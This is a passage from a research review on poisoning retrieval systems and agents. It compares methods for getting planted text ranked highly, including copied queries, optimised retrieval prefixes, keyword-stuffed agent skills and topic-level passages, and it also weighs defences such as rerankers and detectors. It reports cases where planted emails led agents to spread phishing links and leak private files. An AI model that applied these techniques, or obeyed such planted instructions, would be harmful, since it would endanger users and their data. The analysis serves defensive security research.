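BM25's saturation limits how much a document can gain by repeating query terms, and dense retrievers have no such rule. This may be why CORE-reason, which repeats the query, accounted for almost all of the attacks' advantage under dense retrieval in Yin and colleagues' pipeline.

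### What stands beside the anchor

The 1.4% success rate with BGE-large seems to conflict with the 98.8% to 100% that Sung and colleagues found with bge-small. The size of the collection doesn't explain the difference. Tamber and Lin also tested BGE-large on SciFact and NFCorpus, where a random passage with one copy of the query added reached the top five 42.3% of the time on SciFact but only 6.8% on NFCorpus.

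Some of the remaining gap comes from how success was counted, since Sung and colleagues added five texts and accepted any place in the top ten. But with their hybrid retriever, a single text did nearly as well as five. The text placed beside the query probably matters more. An instruction to translate the answer has hardly any subject of its own to compete with the query's, unlike a random web passage.

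Tamber and Lin's results with scrambled text support this. They replaced the random passage with the same number of words drawn at random from the whole collection. With one copy of the query at the start, the success rate rose from 42.3% to 99.5% on SciFact and from 6.8% to 57.9% on NFCorpus. They suggest that the inserted query more easily sways text without a coherent context. This is consistent with the averaging model, in which sentences about one subject have vectors that point in roughly the same direction and reinforce each other. The vectors of unrelated words partly cancel out, so the copied query has more influence.

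Copied words also help much more in a document that is already close to the query. When Tamber and Lin put the query at the start of the passage that BGE-large had ranked fifth, the passage moved to first place 54.6% of the time. The same insertion never moved a random passage to first place. A seller with a relevant listing therefore has much more to gain from copying the query than an outsider with an off-topic payload.

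Success also depends on the kind of query. Tamber and Lin point out that copying worked best on SciFact and a collection about climate change, both of which use claims as queries. Claims tend to be long, and a long anchor makes up more of the passage. But length can't be the whole reason, because the queries in FiQA, a collection of financial questions, are nearly as long as SciFact's, and one copy in a random passage succeeded only 6.8% of the time there. An anchor can also fail when the competing passages are strong, as on a collection of arguments where Chang and colleagues found that copying the query got a payload into the top five only about 20% of the time.

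### Adding a sentence to a relevant passage

The right-hand columns of the table above are closer to the case of someone adding a payload to a page that is already good. The inserted sentences were random and unrelated to the query, but 54% to 84% of the edited passages still ranked in the top five when the sentence came at the end.

Putting the sentence at the start lowered the rate for every retriever, by 17 to 28 points for most of them. This fits the finding that most encoders give extra weight to the beginning of a text. Adding two sentences at the start lowered the rate further, to between 16% and 39%. The original passages average three or four sentences, so two more is a large addition.

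These figures probably understate how well an edited page keeps its rank. Tamber and Lin added the edited passage to the collection as a new document, so it had to compete with its own unedited original, which by design was the top result. A site owner who edits a page replaces the old version, so the edited page doesn't have to compete with it.

An attacker without a relevant page can have a language model write one. Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o for passages of about 100 words that answered the query perfectly, then put a random sentence at the start of each. With BGE-large, 70.1% of these reached the top five and 35.7% ranked first, compared with 56.3% and 8.7% for the edited web passages. Part of the gain in first places must come from the new passages having no original to outrank. Even so, an attacker can replace a conspicuous copy of the query with fluent text on the same subject.

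The five retrievers did not penalize hateful text more than random text. Tamber and Lin compared adding random sentences to passages with adding hateful ones of similar length, and every retriever put slightly more of the passages with hateful sentences in the top five.

### Rerankers and language-model judges

Copied queries were less effective in the later stages when a language model scored the passages. Tamber and Lin tested four rerankers, which ranked the added passage together with BM25's top 100, and two language models that rated each passage's relevance from 0 to 3. They gave these models the added passage whether or not a retriever would have found it.

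| Edit, made once | Rerankers: in the top five | GPT-4o: rated 3 | GPT-4o: rated 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query at start of random passage | 9–37% | 0% | 0% |
| Random sentence at start of relevant passage | 42–74% | 53% | 98% |
| Random sentence at end of relevant passage | 88–97% | 31% | 96% |

Pasting the query at the start of a random passage never misled GPT-4o, even with three copies, and rarely misled the smaller Llama-3.1 8B. If a pipeline uses a language model like these as its reranker, a pasted query may get an off-topic document through first-stage retrieval but not past the reranker. The four dedicated rerankers gave much less protection. With three copies of the query, between 43% and 61% of the random passages reached their top five.

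Random sentences in relevant passages did far better, and Tamber and Lin call GPT-4o highly susceptible to them. The 98% figure is weak evidence for that, because their rating scale defines a 2 as a passage whose answer may be "hidden amongst extraneous information", so a 2 is arguably the right rating for these passages. The 53% that received a 3 are clearer mistakes, since that rating is for passages dedicated to the query. Whether the rating was reasonable makes no difference to an attacker, provided that the passage reaches the generator.

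GPT-4o gave more top ratings when the sentence came first, but retrievers and rerankers generally ranked the passage higher when the sentence came last.

### Training a detector

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to recognise edited passages. Both learned from examples of copied queries and keywords, but for inserted sentences the first learned from random web sentences and the second from hateful ones. The first classifier missed at most 2.2% of passages with a copied query on any of seven datasets. It missed at most 1% of passages with a random web sentence on six of the datasets, but 8.9% on the seventh, a collection of papers about COVID-19.

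The second classifier did worse on sentences unlike those in its training data, missing 12% to 26% of the random sentences. It also wrongly flagged 12.6% of the clean passages in FiQA, possibly because people write more coarsely in forums than in reference texts.

Tamber and Lin present detection as a hard problem. The first classifier's results make detection look easier, though the classifier had seen the same kinds of edit in training. Its false alarms would be a nuisance at scale, since it flagged 1.2% of MS MARCO, or about 106,000 passages.

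They also told GPT-4o not to give the top rating to any passage with unrelated content. The share of passages with random sentences that got the top rating fell from about 42% to about 10%, but roughly 90% still received at least a 2. The stricter prompt also made GPT-4o's ratings agree less with human annotators' ratings. On one set of queries, the average error on the four-point scale rose from 0.56 to 0.64.

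### Lists of keywords

An attacker who doesn't know the query might list every term that seems relevant. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested this on skills, which are packages of instructions an AI agent can look up and load for a task. Many skills come from public marketplaces where anyone can publish. For each of 440 queries, the retriever used a small embedding model to compare the query with the skills' descriptions and keywords. It then returned the five closest matches from a pool of 177 genuine skills and any the attacker had added.

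Malicious skills stuffed with generic keywords reached the top five for 12.27% of queries, compared with 31.82% for unmodified benign skills. Badhe and colleagues attribute the lower rate to dilution. The lists contained terms for a whole subject area, so most of the words were irrelevant to any one query. A copied query contains only words the user typed, which is why repeating it can raise a document's rank even though a longer list of keywords lowers it.

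When a language model optimised the keyword attack, its success rate rose to 37.73%. That is three times the rate of the crude lists but only six percentage points above the benign skills, so much of the gain merely undid the harm. The highest rate, 91.82%, came from publishing several differently worded versions of one malicious skill, which together took 2.8 of the five places on average. In *Surviving the Router*, Najjar, Scionis and colleagues (2026) found an even larger loss for malicious skills written without retrieval in mind. These skills ranked first for about 11% of tasks, compared with 100% for the benign versions.

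Badhe and colleagues also tried a filter that compared each skill's instructions and permissions with its description. It removed every keyword-stuffed skill but rejected 158 of the 177 genuine ones, often because their instructions contained ordinary strings such as "post" or "http". The agent then found the right skill for 6.14% of queries, down from 62.5%. They recommend analysing each skill's code once, when someone publishes it, instead of matching strings during every search.

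## Hidden instructions with and without text optimised for retrieval

An attacker can use a program to find text that a dense retriever will rank highly, instead of guessing. The program tries many short texts, scores each one and keeps the best, which may be shorter than the query itself. Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) used such a search on hidden instructions, the payloads that have least in common with users' queries. The search produces a retrieval prefix, a short text that the attacker adds to a payload to bring it close to a query in embedding space.

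The researchers used eleven collections from BEIR, a public benchmark for search systems. The collections vary widely in size and cover web search, medicine, finance, fact-checking and other subjects. For each of 100 queries per collection, the researchers added one document and counted a success if that document ranked in the top five. The payload was an instruction for the model to disregard other sources and give one fixed answer, so it was unrelated to the subject of any query.

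On its own, this payload never reached the top five in any of the eleven collections. Chang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck for indirect prompt injection. This is true of instructions like theirs, but results from three of the collections show that other kinds of malicious text are retrieved far more easily.

| Added text | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
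| False answer to the question | 56% | 46% | 100% |
| Instruction that contains the question | 73% | 75% | 99% |
| False answer with the question copied in | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Unrelated instruction with a ten-token retrieval prefix | 99% | 74% | 100% |

The third row comes from Zou and colleagues, who added five texts per question and measured the share of the top five places those texts took. The other rows come from Chang and colleagues, who added one text and measured how often it reached the top five. The first and last rows also use a newer encoder (gte-modernbert-base) than the middle three (Contriever), so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences are clear, and even an instruction ranks well if it quotes its target question.

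The result also differs when the instruction is added to a page that already ranks. When Yin and colleagues appended a fixed instruction to relevant product listings, between half and two-thirds of them were still retrieved.

### One part for the retriever, one for the model

In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues introduced the idea of building a malicious text from two parts, one for the generator and one for the retriever. For the generator, they had a language model write a short passage supporting the false answer, then checked that a model given the passage as its only source produced that answer. This took about two attempts on average. They then added the part for the retriever in front.

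That first part depended on what the attacker knew. An attacker without access to the retriever used the question itself. An attacker with the retriever's weights started from the question and swapped words, guided by gradients, to raise the similarity between the question and the whole text.

The extra access gave little advantage over copying the question. The attack text's share of the top five places rose by four points on NQ and five on MS MARCO, but the rate of false answers stayed the same on NQ and fell by one point on MS MARCO. Zou and colleagues suspect that the swaps slightly damaged the text's meaning, and that a copied question also makes the generator more likely to give the false answer.

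Two comparison attacks used strings optimised for either the retriever or a language model, but not both. The meaningless strings optimised for the retriever took 99% of the top five places on NQ but produced the false answer only 1% of the time. The strings optimised for a language model took none of those places and produced the false answer 2% of the time.

Chang and colleagues keep this division but let the second part be any instruction.

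### The search for a prefix

Let $q$ be the query, $a$ the payload, $x$ the prefix and $E$ the encoder. The attacker looks for the prefix that maximises

$$f(x)=\cos\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\|\,a)\big)$$

where $\|$ joins two texts. The formula scores the prefix and payload together, as the retriever will.

The attacker doesn't know what score the combined text has to beat. Chang and colleagues state that finding a prefix sure to beat an unknown threshold is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. They therefore look for a prefix whose score is close to the highest possible for its length.

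An attacker can optimise the prefix using only an embedding service. Having written the payload and chosen the query, the attacker can embed the query and the prefixed payload, then compute the cosine similarity between the two vectors. This requires neither the encoder's weights nor any contact with the system under attack, except to place the document. The search program proposes prefixes, scores them this way and favours words from the higher-scoring ones in later proposals.

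The researchers also prove that the number of scores needed grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size if each token adds its own fixed amount to the score. Real encoders don't meet this condition, because each token affects the vectors of the others. The proof helps explain why the search might be fast, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

Chang and colleagues paid $0.21 per target query to produce a prefix with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small or Voyage AI's voyage-3.5-lite, and up to $0.76 with a model from Alibaba. With the three open-weight encoders they timed, the search for a prefix took 1.6 to 7.6 minutes on one processor. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text in this way, also worked with access only to OpenAI's service, using ten added texts to cover many queries about one topic.

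Surprisingly, a short prefix can outweigh a whole payload. Under the averaging model, if the payload has a similarity of −0.1 with the query and a perfectly matching prefix makes up a tenth of the text, the combined similarity is only 0.01. But when Chang and colleagues put a prefix built for one payload in front of others, the similarity rose from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76. To reach 0.76 under the averaging model, even a perfect prefix would need about 78% of the weight.

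Some of those payloads may have been short, which would explain part of the difference. But the search presumably also finds words that influence the vector far more than their number suggests. Tamber and Lin's experiments with copied queries are consistent with this, since repeating the query three times helped more than an average of the parts would predict.

### Results by prefix length

The next table gives the percentage of queries for which the added document reached the top five, for prefixes of three, five and ten tokens.

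| Collection | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 77.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| FiQA (finance) | 31.6% | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| NQ (general questions) | 7.0% | 48.8% | 98.6% |
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 papers) | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 1.8% | 16.6% | 77.5% |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
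| Average of all eleven | 28.4% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

The attack was near-perfect on eight of the eleven corpora, although Chang and colleagues describe it as near-perfect on all of them. On MS MARCO, about one attempt in four failed, and results varied a good deal between runs of the search, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points. Prefixes of around 15 tokens typically raised the success rate on MS MARCO and ArguAna above 80%.

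The researchers also measured how high the added document ranked within the top five, using the mean reciprocal rank. This averages a score for each query, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, and 0 if the document misses the top five. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims, the document reached the top five for 99.8% of queries but had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63, so it must often have ranked below first. A system that passes only one or two documents to its generator would have excluded it for some queries.

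Copying the query had uneven results, but its low success rate on ArguAna (about 20%) comes from a comparison that put copying at a disadvantage. Chang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens, up to 20, and ArguAna's queries are whole arguments that average 193 words, so the copied text was apparently only a small part of the query.

For false answers, the optimised prefix was shorter than a copied question but did not improve the attack. Chang and colleagues repeated Zou and colleagues' experiment with one added text and LLaMA-2-7B. On NQ, a two-token prefix and a copied question both produced the false answer 58% of the time. On MS MARCO, the copied question succeeded 61% of the time, while no prefix of up to five tokens exceeded 54%. Retrieval does not explain this difference, because a five-token prefix got the text into the top five slightly more often than the copied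 question did. The result fits Zou and colleagues' suspicion that the question also helps at the generation stage.

### Competition from genuine documents

To understand why the attack failed more often on some collections, Chang and colleagues looked at the similarity between each query and the fifth-best genuine document. They call this similarity the corpus competition level, and it is the score the added document has to beat.

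A query with many good answers in the corpus is harder to attack than one with few. On MS MARCO, the competition level averaged about 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. On NFCorpus, it averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed.

This is partly true by definition, since an added document fails exactly when the fifth-best genuine document scores higher. The useful finding is that competition varies enough between queries to decide the outcome. If every prefix had raised the payload to a similarity of 0.95, the payload would have been retrieved whether the fifth-best genuine document scored 0.75 or 0.82.

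The researchers found no link between the size of a corpus and the attack's success. The document reached the top five for 99.8% of queries on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, but for only 87.6% on TREC-COVID, which has 171,000. Size can still matter indirectly, because adding genuine documents to a corpus can never lower the fifth-best score, and adding relevant ones will often raise it.

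### Prefixes on unfamiliar encoders

The main results assume that the attacker can get vectors from the encoder the target system uses. Chang and colleagues first tested the attack under this assumption on eight encoders, using the FiQA collection. It succeeded every time on seven and 90% of the time on OpenAI's. They conclude that larger, newer or commercial encoders are no safer.

That conclusion rests on one collection, FiQA, where the attack generally works well. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested a different attack and found that vulnerability to planted documents varied substantially between retrievers and between datasets. Encoders that look equally weak on FiQA might differ on a collection where planted documents face stronger competition from other documents.

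Chang and colleagues then built prefixes on each encoder and used them against the other encoders. The next table shows averages of their individual results.

| Encoder under attack | Prefix built on the same encoder | Prefixes built on the other seven: average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 91% | 90–100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 87% | 70–90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 81% | 70–100% |
| Alibaba text-embedding-v4 | 100% | 81% | 60–100% |
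| Voyage | 100% | 50% | 30–60% |
| GTE | 100% | 46% | 40–60% |
| Contriever | 100% | 34% | 20–40% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 20% | 0–30% |

They observe that prefixes transfer well within the Qwen family, the first four encoders in the table. Family resemblance explains only a small part of this pattern, because the Qwen encoders seem to be easy targets for any prefix. A prefix from one Qwen model succeeded on another 91% of the time on average, and a prefix from outside the family succeeded 81% of the time. Qwen prefixes succeeded on the other four encoders only 36% of the time.

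Prefixes built on OpenAI's encoder worked best overall, averaging 74% across all eight encoders, including OpenAI's own. That encoder was also the hardest to attack with prefixes built on other encoders. The percentages for individual pairs are all multiples of ten, so each probably comes from about ten queries, and small differences between them are unreliable.

The OpenAI encoder was also unusually sensitive to the position of the prefix. A prefix built for the start of a text lost almost all its effect when moved 20 tokens further in. On most of the other encoders, it still succeeded more than half the time wherever the researchers put it.

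Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs to know the target's encoder or make a good guess. Guessing may not be very hard, since many companies rent their encoder from one of a few providers and an attacker can rent the same one. But if a company used an encoder nobody else can query, such as one it had trained further on its own documents, the attacker could not get exact scores.

Other attacks transfer better. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) optimises documents against one retriever while preserving their meaning. On average, these documents reached the top ten of five unfamiliar retrievers 64.7% of the time. *Confundo* (2026), which trains a language model to write malicious texts, reports near-perfect retrieval even by encoders not used in training. Training against three encoders at once also made the attack more successful on others. These attacks probably transfer better because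 any competent encoder will place a fluent text about the right subject near the query, while a string of a few tokens may depend on the peculiarities of one encoder.

### What happened after retrieval

Chang and colleagues also tested the later stages. In the simpler test, twelve open-weight language models answered queries from the eleven collections using the retrieved documents, and an attack succeeded if it made the model give the fixed answer. The success rate averaged about 65% over all combinations of model and collection and reached 90% in roughly a fifth of them, though the researchers describe success rates as often close to 100%.

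Retrieval can't explain most of those failures. The document reached the top five for every query on both HotpotQA and DBPedia, a collection of searches for people, places and things, but the attack succeeded 93% of the time on DBPedia and 53% on HotpotQA, averaged over the models. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which doesn't count an attack as successful if the model already gave the fixed answer without it.

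The harder test used a mailbox from the Enron email archive and AI agents that could search it and act on the results. Claude Sonnet 4 generated ten questions from one user's correspondence, and the researchers planted one email per question. The aims of the hidden instructions included spreading a phishing link and running code to steal a private file. The agents often reworded the user's question before searching, so the prefix had to match a query the attacker hadn't seen.

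The email with the optimised prefix still reached the top five in 98% to 100% of cases. Copying the question into the email did as well in every task but one, where the rate fell to 56% with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. The prefix was therefore unnecessary for most of these tasks. These results don't fit well with the researchers' description of query copying as largely ineffective, though a single mailbox probably offers less competition than MS MARCO.

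Once it had the email, a single GPT-4o agent almost never ran the planted code, but it usually sent the phishing link to the user's contacts. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, up to 80% of runs leaked the private file. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code never saw the email and trusted the request because it came from another agent.

They also compared these results with a frozen-context test. In the file-theft task with several GPT-4o agents, the frozen test gave 58%, compared with 80% for an email containing both the prefix and the question. They take this as evidence that frozen tests can understate the risk. With GPT-4o-mini, however, the frozen test gave the higher figure, 54% compared with 36% for the email. Ten questions and five repetitions are too few to settle the point. The frozen payload also lacked the copied question, which may have made the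 email look more relevant to the agents.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to the same instructions. The retrieval results are less tied to the generator's age.

Simple defences at the retrieval stage, such as rewording the query or filtering out unnatural text, gave little protection once the attacker adapted to them.

### Conditions that favoured the attacker

In all the main experiments, the attacker knew the query and built a prefix for it. When agents reworded the query, the attacker didn't know the exact wording of the search, but the reworded searches kept the subject of the original question. Prefixes cost $0.21 each, so an attacker could afford them for many likely questions, if the target accepts that many documents.

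Chang and colleagues also used dense retrieval alone in every test, and acknowledge that they did not evaluate hybrid retrieval or reranking. A prefix that ranks highly by cosine similarity may contain few of the query's exact words, so adding BM25 could make the attack harder. A reranker could too, because it would use a different model from the one the attacker optimised against.

*SilentRetrieval* gives some idea of how much these stages might remove, although its attack promotes false information and its documents read more naturally than a prefix attached to an instruction. The next table shows how often its documents reached the top ten on NQ and how often the attack then changed the answer.

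| Pipeline | In the top ten | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Hybrid retrieval | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Dense retrieval and reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | 67.3% | 41.5% |

Together, the two stages stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the reranker stopped more of them than the other stage did. They might stop a larger share of attacks that use unrelated instructions, since such instructions are easier for a reranker to reject. GPT-4o was strict with the pasted queries in Tamber and Lin's off-topic passages, but it is unknown whether a reranker would be equally strict with an optimised prefix.

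### An earlier end-to-end study

De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) had already tested a complete pipeline in *Rag 'n Roll*, using 119 questions from the NQ dataset. For each question, they planted a document with a false answer. Their database also held 3,000 unrelated articles and one genuine article per question. A dense retriever passed six passages to the generator, Llama 3 8B.

The added text came from several existing methods for raising a document's rank and was placed either at the start of the document or directly before the false answer.

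| Planted document | Malicious passages among the six | False answer only | False and correct answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 1.92 | 19.3% | 18.5% |
| Question copied at the start | 2.01 | 23.5% | 19.3% |
| Question copied before the false answer | 2.64 | 38.7% | 19.3% |
| Linking sentences before the false answer | 2.48 | 37.0% | 16.0% |
| Gradient-optimised text before the false answer (PAT) | 2.14 | 24.4% | 17.6% |

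Text at the start of the document hardly helped. The system split documents into passages, so this text often ended up in a different passage from the false answer. The linking sentences came from the method of Chen and colleagues.

Chang and colleagues cite this study for the claim that copying the query doesn't always ensure retrieval, but it offers only limited support for that. Even with no added text, nearly a third of the passages that reached the generator were malicious, and copying the question raised the share to 44%. These are averages, so there may have been questions for which no malicious passage got through, but retrieval was not the main obstacle. De Stefano and colleagues conclude that higher ranks did not make the attacks reliable, and that the generator was the last line of defence.

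The generator usually had both the genuine article and the false one. When the planted document had no added text, the generator gave only the correct answer 42.9% of the time. In a smaller test with 20 questions and six malicious documents for each, the attack's success rate fell from about 60% with one genuine document to about 45% with four. Extra genuine documents can compete with the malicious ones for places in the results and give the generator more evidence against the false answer.

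De Stefano and colleagues also varied the retriever, the reranker and other settings, and most changes made little difference to the attacks. One reranker reduced them, but it also halved the share of questions the system answered correctly without an attack.

The two studies find different bottlenecks, the first in generation and the second in retrieval, because they planted different kinds of text. De Stefano and colleagues planted text about the question in a database with one competing article. This made the text easy to retrieve, but the generator could then compare it with the truth. Chang and colleagues planted an instruction unrelated to anything in the corpus, which had no chance of being retrieved until the prefix supplied a match to the query.

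## When the attacker does not know the query

Chang and colleagues built each retrieval prefix to target one known question, but an attacker who publishes a document in advance usually has to guess what people will type. *Confundo* points out that most attacks on search-backed models assume the user will enter exactly the wording the attacker prepared for.

The attacker may know the question but not how people will phrase it. Someone might type "which blender handles ice without much noise" instead of "quiet blender that crushes ice". The attacker may also know only the topic, such as blenders. In the extreme case, the attacker wants the document to appear whatever people ask.

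Under dense retrieval, a simple calculation shows why the range of possible queries matters. Let $x$ be the vector of one planted passage and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ the vectors of the queries it should match, all of length 1. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, aim the passage at the average query vector $\bar q$, because the passage's average similarity to the queries depends only on that vector:

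$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\cdot x=\bar q\cdot x\le\lVert\bar q\rVert\approx\sqrt{c}$$

Here $c$ is the average similarity between pairs of queries, and the approximation holds when there are many queries. If the queries are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, one passage can reach an average similarity to them of at most 0.95. For questions on one topic with a similarity of 0.5, the limit is 0.71, and for unrelated questions at 0.1 it is 0.32. Even allowing for differences between encoders, a passage at 0.32 would have little chance against the genuine documents in MS MARCO, where Chang and colleagues found that the fifth-best scored about 0.8. The attacker can compensate by adding more passages, each aimed at a group of similar queries.

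Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on nine retrievers and the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Each planted passage contained a fixed message followed by optimised text, and the attacker had the retriever's weights.

| What the attacker knew | Passages added | Queries with an added passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | 100% on all nine retrievers |
| The topic, with sample queries | 10 | More than 50% on six of the nine |
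| A broad sample of web queries | 100 | 5% to 20% on most |

### Paraphrases and rewritten queries

Even an attacker who guesses the user's exact words may not know what query the retriever receives. A shopper discussing a blender might ask "does it crush ice?", which is useless as a search on its own. Many chat systems therefore have a language model rewrite the message as a complete query that includes the blender's name. The retriever then matches documents against the rewritten query, so copying the user's original words into a document should lose more of its effect under BM25 than under dense retrieval.

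Rewording the query seems to weaken attacks only moderately. After rewording, Zou and colleagues' texts still took most of the retrieved places, and Chang and colleagues' planted emails still reached the top five almost every time. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that plants a pair of documents written for the original query. Searches with five rewritten versions of each query still reliably retrieved the documents. Knowing part of the wording can also be enough. In tests by Sung and colleagues, copying four words from the query usually got a text into the top ten.

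Rewording a query also disturbs the ranking of genuine documents. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports that replacing one query word with a synonym lowered nDCG@10 by 22% to 27% on MS MARCO, and that paraphrasing the query lowered it by 13% to 20%. On HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words compared with 6.0 on MS MARCO, paraphrasing lowered it by only about 3%. Some of these losses come from poor substitutions, such as one that produced a question about when a phone was "arriving out". Still, when rewording weakens a planted document's match to the query, the genuine documents it competes with may also match less well.

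### Questions on one topic

For the topic-level test in the table, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, including Harry Potter, built the passages from half of the queries on each, and tested them on the other half. Passages filled with copies of sample queries failed on every retriever except Contriever, so an attacker needed optimised text to cover questions outside the sample.

A simulated perfect attack inserted the average query vectors directly, without finding text that produces them. The real passages achieved most of this attack's success, so better optimisation would not have helped much more. The main limit was how widely the questions on a topic varied.

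The attack's success depends heavily on the cutoff. Ten passages often missed the top ten, but at least one reached the top 100 for nearly every query on all nine retrievers. A system that reranks 100 candidates would pass that passage to the reranker, which would then have to reject it.

The attacker doesn't need access to the weights either. In a later test with *TROPT*, at least one of ten planted passages reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of unseen Harry Potter queries, both on an open encoder and on OpenAI's, which the attacker could use only as a paid service. Harry Potter is a convenient topic, however, because most of the queries probably contain the name, while questions about kitchen equipment, for example, would have less in common.

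In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited existing documents instead of adding new ones, to push a model's answers for or against a controversial proposal across dozens of questions. A language model first added missing subtopics to a document without changing its stance. A program then added a short string, optimised on an openly available ranking model, to make the document match all the questions more closely.

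They first tried this on 29 topics from MS MARCO, with about 22 queries each. For each topic, they edited the passage with the lowest average rank in a list of 1,000.

| Edit | Average rise in rank | In the top 500 | In the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the topic's queries copied in | 74 places | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 521 places | 79.5% | 18.4% |

Even a rise of 521 places usually left the passage outside the 50 candidates that a typical system would rerank. The researchers also measured these ranks under conditions that favoured the attacker, with white-box access that allows optimising against the target model.

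Gong and colleagues' second test used retrievers that had not been used in the optimisation. The documents were arguments for and against more than 80 proposals from the website ProCon.org, and GPT-4o wrote the questions. The researchers edited the five least relevant documents on one side of each debate. The next table shows how many percentage points that side's share of the top three places rose, first for documents against the proposal and then for documents in favour.

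| Retriever | Topic-FlipRAG | One copied question |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 25.6 / 21.6 | 12.0 / 8.7 |
| ANCE | 20.1 / 20.6 | 14.9 / 9.8 |
| DPR | 18.8 / 16.4 | 14.1 / 8.3 |

Copying a single question from the topic achieved 40% to 75% of the gain with far less effort. In a separate comparison of Topic-FlipRAG's two parts, the chosen side's share rose from 43% to 51% with the language model's edits alone, to 59% with the optimised string alone and to 70% with both. Editing the five most relevant documents instead raised the share to 79%, further evidence that an attacker gains most from a document that already matches.

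Gong and colleagues appear to have built their edits from the same questions they used to score the edits, so their results show that one document can match a known list of varied questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif's test on unseen queries is better evidence about an attacker who has to guess the query.

### One question, several searches

Agentic retrieval splits a question into several narrower searches. A document that copies the full question must match one of these to be retrieved, but it has several chances.

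If each of $m$ searches retrieves the document with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

An injected document with a 20% chance of being retrieved in each of four independent searches has a 59% chance of being retrieved at least once. Real searches on the same topic are not independent, because a document that matches one is more likely to match the others. If every search retrieved the same documents, the chance would stay at 20%. Each search also brings in more genuine documents, which may compete for the few places in the generator's input.

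A search found no experiment that measures how splitting a question affects an attack's success. The topic-level results suggest that splitting would favour documents built to match many related questions over those that copy one question in full.

The evidence on rewriting is also incomplete for tests that measure the final answer. Gong and colleagues ran their answer tests in a pipeline that rewrites each question using the conversation so far. With Contriever, the stance of the answers moved by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with about 0.24 from ordinary variation without an attack. The attack still shifted the answers despite the rewriting, but they didn't repeat the test without rewriting, so the effect of rewriting is unknown.

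### Any question at all

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) was the first well-known attempt to cover unrelated queries. The attack divided queries into clusters and optimised a passage for each. With up to 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, its success rate exceeded 50% even on the retrievers that were harder to attack. The passages also worked in collections on other subjects, such as finance.

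Ben-Tov and Sharif got much lower rates from the same method. With 100 passages on MS MARCO, its passages reached the top ten for under 6% of queries, while those from their own method did so for 5% to 20% on most retrievers. A single passage from their own method did not reach the top ten for any query. Besides the smaller number of passages, they point to a flaw in the older method as a reason for its lower rates. It optimises the tokens fed to the encoder, but an attacker can publish only text. When the encoder splits that text into tokens again, they may differ from the ones the attacker optimised.

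*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports newer measurements, also made with the older kind of search and full access to the weights. The table gives the percentage of unseen queries for which at least one of 50 planted passages reached the top 20.

| Retriever | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
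| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Contriever is so easy to attack partly because it ranks by the dot product without scaling vectors to length 1. A passage with a very long vector can therefore score highly for many different queries, and the $\sqrt{c}$ limit doesn't apply. Much of the earlier research used Contriever, so the results of that research can make attacks on unknown queries look easier than they are on other retrievers.

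When the researchers planted passages built using one retriever in the corpus of another, the success rate stayed below 1% for every pair of retrievers. An attacker who knows neither the queries nor the retriever would rarely succeed with this method.

The zeros for GTE don't show that it is safe, because a stronger search might succeed. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a small Qwen3 encoder and gte-modernbert (a different model from the GTE in the table) were about as vulnerable to their topic-level attack as the average retriever.

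### Hiding a document

An attacker may instead try to remove a page from the results, for example by leaving a comment under a critical article. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) assume in *Someone Hid It!* that this attacker can read the page and add a few words to it, but does not know the queries, the retriever or the rest of the corpus.

Li and colleagues first have a language model write queries that the page might answer. A program then looks for a short string that lowers the page's similarity to the closest of those queries. Between rounds, it alters the queries to bring them closer to the page again, so that the string has to work against more than the first guesses. The whole process runs on a substitute model, a small version of Qwen1.5. Li and colleagues reason that good encoders all group texts by subject, so a string that pushes a page out of its group on one encoder should often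 do so on another.

They tested this on economics, psychology, biology and robotics, with about 100 queries and 50,000 to 62,000 documents per subject. They added a string to the end of every relevant document and measured recall, here the share of a query's relevant documents that reach the top 50.

| Retriever | Recall before | Recall after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% | −6.7 |
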